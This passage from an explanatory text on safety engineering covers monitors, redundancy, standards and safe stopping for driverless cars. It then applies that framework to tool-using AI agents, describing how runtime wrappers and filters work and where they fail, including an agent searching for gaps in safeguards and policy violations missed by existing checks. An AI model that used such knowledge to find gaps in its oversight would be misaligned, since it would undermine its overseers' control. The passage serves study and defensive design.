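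### What a simple monitor can miss

A perfect channel must enforce the right property and be able to act. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. The chosen computer gave correct commands but could not send them to the pumps. An independent monitor measured the fuel levels and produced a warning, but the flight warning computer followed a rule to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check safety properties of the whole aircraft, such as how much fuel each tank should contain, because components often meet their own requirements while the aircraft is in danger.

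A second channel can also act when it should not. If either channel can stop the robot arm, a false alarm from either one will stop it. On a factory floor this wastes time, but a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway may cause a crash. A second channel is therefore worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes, and Littlewood and Rushby include the harm from each channel's false alarms in the total risk.

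Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is difficult to build guards for many machines without using AI to perceive the surroundings. A light beam around a robot cell can be simple enough that designers can claim it is perfect, unlike a program that has to recognise pedestrians. A trained pedestrian detector has a known, nonzero error rate, so p_B is 1 and the bound gives no benefit. Its designers must still account for two fallible channels whose failures have an unknown covariance.

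### Mobileye's two ways of driving

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has tried to build two fallible channels that differ as much as possible. Testing directly for a very low failure rate would take a billion hours of driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed avoiding this by dividing the sensing system into subsystems and combining their results by majority.

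Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes the design that followed. In most automated cars, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) contribute different parts of one picture of the road, so they cannot replace each other. Mobileye instead built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Each set of sensors has to detect everything that matters and build a complete model of the surroundings. The production car combines the two systems, with the cameras as the main one.

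In *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, Mobileye claims that it can validate the two subsystems with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. The 3/n rule gives figures of about this size. If each subsystem drives 30,000 hours without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in 10,000 per hour. Two independent subsystems would then fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours.

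The two channels in this design are more likely to fail independently than two networks that use the same images. Darkness blinds a camera but not a lidar, and a printed picture of a person may fool a camera but shows up as a flat surface on lidar. Yet heavy rain can impair both, and if the same company writes the software for both, one misunderstanding of a traffic rule could affect both. If 5% of failures are shared, the joint rate is about one in 200,000 hours, rather than the one in 100 million expected if they failed independently. Testing each channel in a separate fleet cannot reveal which failures are shared, so engineers have to run both channels on the same journeys, and they need many journeys because the failures are rare.

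### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Combining two or three channels is simple only when the question has two possible answers. If two of three systems detect an obstacle, the car can treat the obstacle as real. But Mobileye's *Driving AI* describes three systems that propose turning left, turning right and continuing straight. There is no majority, and averaging the left and right turns could steer the car into whatever lies between them.

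Mobileye's design has three parts. The Primary proposes a path, the Guardian checks whether it is safe, and the Fallback supplies another path if the Guardian rejects it. The Guardian only accepts or rejects a path, so the system doesn't need agreement on which path is best.

The car stays safe if only one of the three parts fails. If the Primary proposes a dangerous path, the Guardian rejects it and the car follows the Fallback. If the Guardian wrongly rejects a good path, the car still follows the Fallback, which is safe. If the Fallback is faulty, the car does not use it, because the Guardian has accepted the Primary's path. At least two parts must therefore fail before the car does something dangerous. If each part fails independently with probability p, the probability that at least two fail is about 3p², the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. When p is one in 10,000, this is 3 in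 100 million. The design solves the problem of comparing paths, but it does not prevent failures that share a cause. For example, if all three parts rely on a map that omits a new junction, they may all fail there.

The Guardian corresponds to the switching rule in the Simplex architecture. The Simplex proof assumes that the rule is correct, while Mobileye's calculation allows for errors by the Guardian.

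Other designs combine these methods. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses one channel to combine data from all the sensors and drive the car comfortably. The car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates two or more safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor, so one faulty sensor can neither hide an obstacle nor cause an emergency stop. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) first uses a voter to discard outputs that deviate strongly from those of the other AI models. It backs this up with a separate perception path that uses simpler algorithms and no AI, an arrangement closer to Littlewood and Rushby's unequal pair. The simpler path may recognise far fewer kinds of object, but it should not share the AI models' blind spots.

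Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, no longer treat an average failure rate as enough. They require the system to fail no more often than human drivers and to eliminate unreasonable risk, with the company stating openly which risks it considers unreasonable. The second requirement covers failures that an average hides. For example, a car that halved road deaths overall but regularly failed to stop for wheelchairs would meet the first requirement but should fail the second.

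### Where numerical targets come from

Regulators in other industries set targets by dividing a tolerable number of accidents among the possible causes. Littlewood and Rushby repeat one such derivation for airliners. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. The derivation assumes that each aircraft has ten critical systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of these 100 conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each may occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

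IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a failure target, which depends on whether the safety function acts only occasionally, on demand, or works all the time.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
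| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A brake that acts when somebody breaks a light beam belongs in the middle column, where 30,000 trials without a failure would support even the upper limit of SIL 4. A learned network that steers a car, however, works continuously, so supporting even the upper limit of SIL 1 takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or about 34 years.

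Engineers apply these numbers mainly to hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. Software faults are present from the start. For software, IEC 61508 recommends methods of design, review and testing that become stricter with each level, and it does not require developers to measure how often faults will appear. The 2010 edition also recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

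### Splitting a requirement between two channels

Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard that rates software from A to D, engineers can divide a strict requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, a method called decomposition. Two elements at level B can together satisfy a level D requirement, as can one at C and one at A. One element can also meet the full level D requirement while the other needs only ordinary quality management.

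This arithmetic doesn't use probabilities, but like multiplying them, it assumes that the two elements fail independently. Engineers must therefore first analyse which failures could affect both elements, and freedom from interference alone is not enough to establish independence.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that the 2018 edition also lets engineers lower the channels' levels only if each channel satisfies the original safety requirement by itself. One channel in a vote of three cannot do this, since the other two can outvote it. The paper therefore concludes that the redundant channels in its own design must keep their original level. So a company cannot build a level D system by adding a voter to three networks developed to a lower level.

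The wrapper design suits the last kind of decomposition. Engineers assign level D to the wrapper and the fallback controller, and only quality management to the network. They then make no claim that the network is safe, which is the dependability perspective expressed in a standard's terms. But the wrapper has to meet the requirement alone, and any perception it needs has to meet it too.

### Hazards without a fault

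ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because a function was not good enough for the situation, or because someone misused it in a foreseeable way. For example, a network might mistake a white trailer for the sky even though the camera and computer work correctly. An analysis of malfunctions under ISO 26262 does not cover the resulting accident, because nothing is broken.

The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers make known hazardous situations safer by improving the function or restricting where it operates. They also search for unknown ones, for example through long road trials and simulation, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

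A redundant computer running the same network would not prevent this error, because it would misidentify the trailer too. For a learned component, the most important shared causes of failure will often be insufficiencies of this kind, such as a gap in the training data.

### Evidence when code coverage means little

Developers of conventional safety software measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests have executed. An untested branch may contain a fault, so strict standards expect high coverage. A typical neural network has few branches and carries out nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input, so testing it on a single photograph can execute almost all of its code. The network's behavior depends on the values of its weights, which code coverage does not measure.

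The National Academies say that the usual ways of verifying code may not be enough for learned components. They expect verification to rely more on interpreting models, measuring uncertainty and monitoring the system as it runs. They also want tests that check whether a model relies on spurious clues. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear, and it could have passed any test in which enough of the bears were shown in snow.

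Three newer documents address learned components. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first. The second needs additional methods to show properties those standards do not cover, and nobody has yet identified adequate methods for the third. The document is a technical report, so it contains guidance rather than requirements, but ISO and IEC began work on a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, adapts the two vehicle standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional form that ISO must renew, replace or withdraw after three years. UL 4600, whose third edition of 2023 added autonomous trucks, covers the safety of autonomous products as a whole.

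They differ considerably in the evidence they look for:

| Standard | Main evidence when a system contains a learned component |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Conventional verification of the parts around the network |
| ISO 26262 | The same, with an analysis of failures that could affect several elements |
| ISO 21448 | Tests in known hazardous situations and a systematic search for unknown ones |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Measured properties of the model, such as robustness, together with supervision by conventional parts |
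| ISO/PAS 8800 | An argument that connects safety requirements to the data, the training, the tests and monitoring in service |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that supports every claim with evidence and reasoning, and indicators that show in service whether the claims still hold |

The later documents move the burden of proof from the code to the data. This makes sense because the data determine what the network does, but the National Academies note that data can never specify behaviour completely. Nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar measurement, so developers have to assume that the network behaves sensibly on inputs between the examples.

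A safety case can make such assumptions explicit so that an assessor can dispute them, but it cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion from them. A machine that has to meet such a target still needs a conventional channel that can meet it without the network.

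## Safe stopping states in autonomous vehicles

A conventional channel that overrides a network needs a safe state to put the machine in, and the argument's seventh premise is that one exists. For the robot arm, that state is standing still with the brakes on. A driverless car can also stop, but the traffic around it keeps moving. Whether the stopped car is safe depends on where it is, what is underneath it and how many other cars have stopped nearby.

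### Safe states and minimal risk conditions

A system is fail-safe if a failure takes it to a safe state. A robot arm's brakes are fail-safe if springs apply them and electric power holds them open, because a power cut then stops the arm. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, though perhaps less well. An airliner's flight controls must be fail-operational because the aircraft cannot stop in the air. A car is somewhere between the two. It can stop, but on a busy road it should leave the traffic first, so its steering and brakes must keep working for perhaps half a minute after a failure.

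J3016, the SAE standard on driving automation, calls the end point of this process a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. As Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the risk does not have to be the lowest available, and the standard states that safety is outside its scope. Meeting this definition is not enough for the seventh premise, because a car standing just beyond a blind bend is stable and stopped but not safe.

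The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pressed SAE for four years to add a minimum safety standard to its definition of "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also regrets that the term may change to "mitigated risk condition". United Nations drafts have already made a similar change. One amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new name is more accurate, since nobody shows that the risk is minimal, but it is even vaguer about how low the risk should be.

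### Who performs the fallback

At SAE Level 3, the automated system drives and a person in the car must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without help from anyone in the car.

A driver needs time to take over from a Level 3 system. If putting down a phone and understanding the traffic takes ten seconds, a car at 60 km/h travels 167 metres in the meantime. The system has to drive safely over that distance, even if a fault caused the handover request, and it needs a fallback in case the driver is asleep. UN Regulation 157, reproduced by the automotive data firm MarkLines, covers systems that keep a car in its lane, and its original text limited them to 60 km/h. It requires these systems to hand over control safely and to be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond properly. The driver can override the system at any time.

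Some driverless cars ask a person in an operations centre for advice when a situation is unclear, which complicates the distinction between Level 3 and Level 4. Smith argues that such a car is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. In that case the remote worker is effectively part of the fallback, so the fallback's failure probability in the accident bound, f, has to include the chance that nobody answers in time.

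### From slowing down to emergency braking

Slowing down is sometimes a better first response than stopping. Suppose a car's sensors can detect an obstacle 60 metres away, its brakes respond after half a second, and it can then brake at 6 m/s². It can stop within that distance from speeds up to 24 m/s (54 mph). If rain halves the detection range, the highest safe speed falls to about 16 m/s. If the wet road also reduces the braking rate to 4 m/s², it falls to just under 14 m/s. The car can therefore continue at a lower speed, as long as the traffic behind it can adjust and the rain does not get worse.

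More serious problems call for stronger responses, which differ in what they require:

| Response | What the car still needs | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and continue | Nearly everything, with reduced range or accuracy | Conditions get worse, or faster traffic comes up behind |
| Pull over | Steering, brakes, power and a good picture of the surroundings | The car hits somebody on the way to the kerb |
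| Stop in the lane | Brakes and enough steering to hold the lane | Other vehicles hit the car or cannot get past |
| Brake as hard as possible | Brakes and a sign that something is in the way | The car behind cannot stop |

The fallback responses that need the least information tend to leave the car in the least safe places. A car that has lost most of its sensors may be able to stop only where it is, although it would be safer at the kerb.

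Pulling over also requires working hardware, so designers can provide a backup computer, a second way to apply the brakes and a separate power supply. Each backup has to last only as long as the manoeuvre. If a backup computer fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a 30-second manoeuvre is less than one in a million.

However, the backup may already have failed before it is needed. If the car tests its backup computer once in a ten-hour shift, the last test was five hours ago on average, and the chance that the computer has failed since then is about one in 2,000, which is 600 times the chance of a failure during the manoeuvre. Testing every ten minutes reduces the chance of an undetected earlier failure to about one in 120,000. Frequent tests therefore reduce the risk more than a quicker manoeuvre would. These figures exclude failures with a common cause,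 such as a short circuit that disables both computers.

### The Cruise crash

Backup hardware would not have prevented the best-known failure of a stopping manoeuvre. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was driving through a San Francisco junction with no passengers. A Nissan with a human driver was in the next lane. A pedestrian had entered the far crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

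Koopman reconstructs the events from two reports written for Cruise, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. The times below are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the Cruise car is going about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; the car has accelerated to about 13.5 mph |
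| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
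| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded driving mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for the last time |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent found that the car could have avoided her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. It found no hardware or software failure, so this was the kind of hazard ISO 21448 addresses, one that arises without a fault.

The emergency braking came late, but it only required the software to detect that something occupied the road ahead, and by then the software was classifying the pedestrian only intermittently. Deciding whether to pull over required much better information, because clearing the lane would have been reasonable after a minor side impact, but almost any movement was dangerous with a person under the car.

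The software misdiagnosed the impact partly because it relied on tracking data from just before the collision, when it was losing track of the pedestrian. The same perception errors that contributed to the collision therefore gave the fallback wrong information. The car's body also blocked the lidar's view of the area close to the bumper. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. A mapping error helped trigger the second movement.

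The car could have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because the trapped pedestrian impeded its motion, one wheel spun, and the software detected that the car was not moving as it should. This check stopped the car even though the software had not correctly identified what had happened, but it took several seconds.

The wrapper lacked correct information about the plant's current state, so the Simplex switching proof could not guarantee that the fallback was safe. One remedy is to require more certainty before a car moves again after a collision. Suppose, using invented figures, that staying in the lane for a minute carries a one in 100,000 chance of a serious injury, and that moving with a person underneath is almost certain to cause one. The car should then move only if the probability that somebody is underneath is below one in 100,000. The true ratio is probably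 extreme too. The software had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, so there was no basis for ruling out a person underneath with that much certainty.

Koopman recommends that, after a crash, an automated car locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it, before moving. He also thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified. Cruise's car waited only a twentieth of a second, and it was already pulling over when staff connected within five seconds of the impact. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

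Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to clear the road quickly, because the company had drawn heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic. He warns readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Parts of Exponent's report are heavily redacted.

What others could learn from the crash depended on how fully Cruise described it. Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) includes the law firm's finding that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection probably disrupted playback in three meetings, and they did not point out the dragging themselves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless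 permits on 24 October, and Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles.

### The San Francisco power cut

Two years after Cruise's car acted before it could get human advice, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, caused trouble in the same city by waiting for human advice.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Smith describes cars that appeared to have stopped in junctions and active lanes, some blocking other Waymo cars.

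The arrangement would work well if one car needing help didn't make others more likely to need it. In a fleet of 1,000 such cars that each need help 1% of the time, ten would need it at any moment on average, and more than 20 would need it less than 0.2% of the time. The power cut, however, made many cars need help at the same time.

A moderate overload can cause long delays. If ten people can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in all, and the cars send 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the newest has to wait half an hour. The queue grows even faster if the waiting cars block others that then ask for help too. These figures are only illustrative, because Waymo's account gives neither the number of requests nor the length of the delays.

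Smith offers other possible explanations. The power cut might have disrupted the wireless network, or the cars might have rejected everything the remote staff suggested. A poor system for sorting and assigning requests could also cause longer delays than a staff shortage would. For instance, staff who answer requests in order of arrival may help a car that is still blocked by another car waiting for help. Waymo's explanation, published shortly afterwards, supports overload as the main problem.

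Several cars can each have good reason to stop and together block a street. On a street with two lanes in each direction, traffic can pass one stopped car, but a second car stopped beside it closes that side of the street, perhaps to an ambulance. The harm from one stop therefore depends on where the other cars are. The accident bound covers one session at a time, so it does not include this harm. An operator needs a separate limit on how many cars may stop in one area, or a way to move stopped cars in the right order.

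During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders, having already trained more than 25,000 of them. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had earlier called for emergency planning that involves local officials and covers lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

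The change to the cars removes some human checks to prevent a backlog of requests. Waymo describes the checks as a precaution from its early deployment, and it is probably right that they no longer suited a larger fleet. But 7,000 crossings, some of which a person had confirmed, are modest evidence that the cars can do without the checks. Even if none had gone wrong, the 3/n rule would only put the failure rate below about one in 2,300 per crossing.

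### The safety record

These failures occurred in an industry whose largest American operator, Waymo, reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Its September 2026 analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver, through the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, regardless of fault, and 95% fewer causing a serious injury or worse. The reported reductions in injury crashes were 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

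Waymo says the 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury-causing crashes. This implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes, compared with the roughly 1,026 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The result comes from the company itself, but it is consistent with earlier work. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises a peer-reviewed study of over 56 million miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Quartz (2026) reports a 94% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles, and says some of the research involved the reinsurer Swiss Re.

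The comparison has limits. In an earlier edition of its data, Waymo describes the baseline as human crash rates on surface streets, which excludes freeways. Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare for a confident comparison. Even 270 million miles without a death would support only the claim that the death rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for all American driving.

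A crash record is also a poor measure of fallback behaviour. If a fleet uses its fallback once in 100,000 miles and 1% of those manoeuvres go badly wrong, 270 million miles produce 27 bad outcomes, which would be hard to notice beside a reduction of 841 crashes. Crash figures leave out cars that block a street or enter a closed lane without hitting anything. So Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have serious weaknesses in how and where they stop.

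### Recalls in 2026

Several of Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned such weaknesses. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded section of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but did not stop. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that a creek swept the car away and crews recovered it four days later. Other cars stalled in a flooded street in Austin, and drivers had to go around them. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

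IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) adds that the software had recognised the hazard. The failure was therefore too mild a response, not a missed detection as in the fifth premise. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

The next recall, of 3,871 cars, followed at least 13 incidents of cars driving into closed freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it developed a way for the cars to detect and avoid the zones. Some cars had passed ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

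The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. One car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo soon withdrew from freeways nationwide. In November it issued two recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand. Each recall apparently covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

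A fallback is difficult in a closed freeway lane because stopping leaves the car among workers and machinery, while leaving may mean merging with fast traffic from an unexpected direction. Staying out is safer, but the car must recognise that it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, known as its operational design domain. In the flood and freeway recalls, Waymo's immediate remedy was to narrow this domain by excluding certain weather, places or roads. An operator that owns its whole fleet can do this quickly, but only after the first cars have encountered the problem.

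Emergency braking, the last resort in the table of responses, reduced the harm in another case. In January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said its car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, according to Motor1, which would mean the car lost almost nine-tenths of its kinetic energy. IBTimes UK reported in its coverage of the flood recall that the child had minor injuries and that an investigation was still under way.

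### What the rules require

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two parallel texts, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, contain the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an explanation by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. An automated system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its operational design domain.

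The rules distinguish systems that need a person to take over on request from systems that do not. The first kind must check that the person is ready before handing over control. AUTOCRYPT explains that if nobody is available or the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. A Level 3 car under these rules therefore needs some fallback of its own.

According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. This is sensible for stopping, because the safety of a stop depends so much on the surroundings and no test track could include every place where a car might have to stop. But it makes in-service reports very important, since they are how a regulator finds out that a stopping strategy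 works badly.

SAE identified a gap in those reports in April 2026. Its proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, concerned a provision on reporting when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. SAE noted that the provision did not require a report if the car reached that condition but stopped in an "unsafe location", a term the regulation does not define, or if conflicts occurred during the manoeuvre. Under that wording, a car that stopped in the middle of a dark junction could count as having completed its fallback successfully. Other provisions might still require a report if somebody was hurt, but those reports would not reveal a pattern of bad stopping places before the first injury.

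Neither text automatically applies everywhere. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, starting a six-month objection period, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United States takes part through the separate agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in that agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the rule, and can give written notice if it finds it cannot. Until the United States completes that process, the UN rule does not govern where a driverless taxi in San Francisco may stop.

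## Where general-purpose agents break the assumptions

Suppose a company's billing software has started charging some customers twice, and the company asks a general-purpose agent to repair it. The agent can change the code, update the customer database and send email from the support address. It has to find and fix the fault, refund the customers who paid twice and tell them what happened. A wrapper between the agent and its tools can block any call.

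This resembles the robot arm's arrangement, but none of the seven premises holds as well as it did for the arm.

| Premise | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineers can test the scope | Fails | Every fault is different, and a repair may involve any file, record or customer |
| 2. The component is isolated | Weakened | The company can keep the agent out of the wrapper, but the job requires channels to live data and customers |
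| 3. Nothing carries over between sessions | Weakened | The company can freeze the weights and erase the memory, but the code, database and mailbox keep what earlier sessions left there |
| 4. A trusted controller can take over in time | Fails | Nobody can calculate which states are recoverable, and no simple program can finish the repair |
| 5. The system detects unfamiliar inputs | Fails | The dangerous surprises are often facts about the company, and the text around them looks ordinary |
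| 6. The safeguards fail independently | Fails | Several safeguards may rely on the same model, and the agent may search for a gap in them |
| 7. A safe state exists | Weakened | Stopping is safe before the first refund but may not be after the four-hundredth |

The first premise fails mainly because there are too few trials. The 3/n rule requires thousands of comparable repairs, and the company may have had only a dozen billing faults in its history. The fifth premise can fail when one table stores amounts in dollars and another in cents. An agent that reads 4,500 cents as dollars will refund a hundred times the correct amount, although nothing in either table looks unusual. The accident bound q·s + u·d + h·f + i is still correct as arithmetic, but the company has no good estimate for most of its terms.

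### Predicting what a tool call will do

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how ordinary software can check a driverless car's manoeuvre before the car carries it out. The software checks the risk of a collision, the area the car could reach, the edges of the road and whether a fallback would still be possible. These checks all rely on a model of how cars move, which is the function f(x, u) in the Simplex proof.

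For the billing agent, f would have to predict what the database, the payment company and the customers do after each call. A one-line change to a table might trigger an old program that emails a new invoice to every customer. Engineers have no equation of motion for this, so they cannot calculate a recoverable region as they did for the braking car.

They may be able to estimate something similar from records of past sessions. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, reduce the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts that engineers choose, such as whether the agent can write to files or has already made an irreversible call. The answers together form the state s. Engineers also sort the possible tool calls into a fixed list of types, one of which stops the agent and hands over to a person.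 The logs then show how often each type of call leads from one state to another. If those probabilities were known exactly, the highest possible chance of harm within k more calls would be

V_k(s) = max over permitted calls a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′)

where V is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a stop. A filter permits only enough calls to keep this value below a chosen limit. Because the formula assumes that the agent always makes the most dangerous permitted call, the bound covers any model behind the filter, and the company can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

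Because Baheri and Wei do not know the exact probabilities, they use the worst ones consistent with the logs. With their filter, seven controllers, six of them built on open-weight models, had no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. By the 3/n rule, this supports a rate of unsafe outcomes below about 0.3% for episodes of the same kind.

The method needs a great deal of data if a permitted call can lead directly to harm. With n logged examples of each combination of state and call, k possible outcomes, R combinations and confidence 1 − δ, the worst case can move up to β/2 of the probability to the most dangerous outcome, where

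β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ))

Suppose a call has three possible outcomes, one of them unsafe, and there are 50 combinations. At 95% confidence, 1,000 harmless examples of each combination still leave an upper bound of 6.6% on the probability of harm from a single call. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take more than four million examples of each combination. With ordinary amounts of data, the filter therefore has to forbid most calls the engineers list as possibly unsafe, and its safety depends largely on that list. If the engineers leave out an outcome that can happen, the guarantee no longer holds.

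Baheri and Wei make two further assumptions that cause trouble for the billing agent. They assume that stopping is always safe, and that the state and the type of call capture everything that affects what happens next. But a customer's reaction to an email depends on its wording, which no short list of call types can capture.

### Harm that depends on meaning

The robot arm's wrapper compares a speed with a limit, regardless of why the arm is moving. Few of the billing agent's calls have such a limit. Deleting every invoice older than March is routine on a test copy of the database but disastrous on the real one. Whether an $80 refund is right depends on whether the customer paid twice. The wrapper can confirm that the account exists and the amount is small, but deciding whether the company owes the money may require reading the contract, the earlier refunds and several emails. A checker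 that could do this would be nearly as complicated as the agent.

A series of calls can also cause harm when each call is acceptable on its own. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a service failure. It reads logs that contain a secret access key, runs commands to summarise them, and prepares a message for the staff's chat channel. Reading logs is necessary and telling colleagues is expected, but the message would reveal the key if the summary does. A filter that looks for the exact key may miss it if the summary has changed its form. A checker cannot tell a harmful session from a harmless one if the parts it has access to are identical.

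Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 tasks in which an agent violated a policy when nothing intervened. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time. Their own system, Cordon, stopped all 45 because it holds back a task's effects until it has examined the whole task. Every task contained a violation, so the result shows that existing checks can miss violations but does not measure how often agents commit them in practice.

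Some rules about meaning can be turned into simple checks on effects. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) proposes ARGUS, a system for agents that improvise after a tool fails. Before the agent changes a file, ARGUS verifies that a separate, byte-for-byte identical copy exists. Checking that the agent ran a backup tool would be weaker, since the tool might have failed or the agent might have used another method. Comparing two files requires no judgement about the agent's plan, so the check is a trusted wrapper in the old sense. The check protects the invoices well but cannot detect an undeserved refund.

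### Stopping halfway

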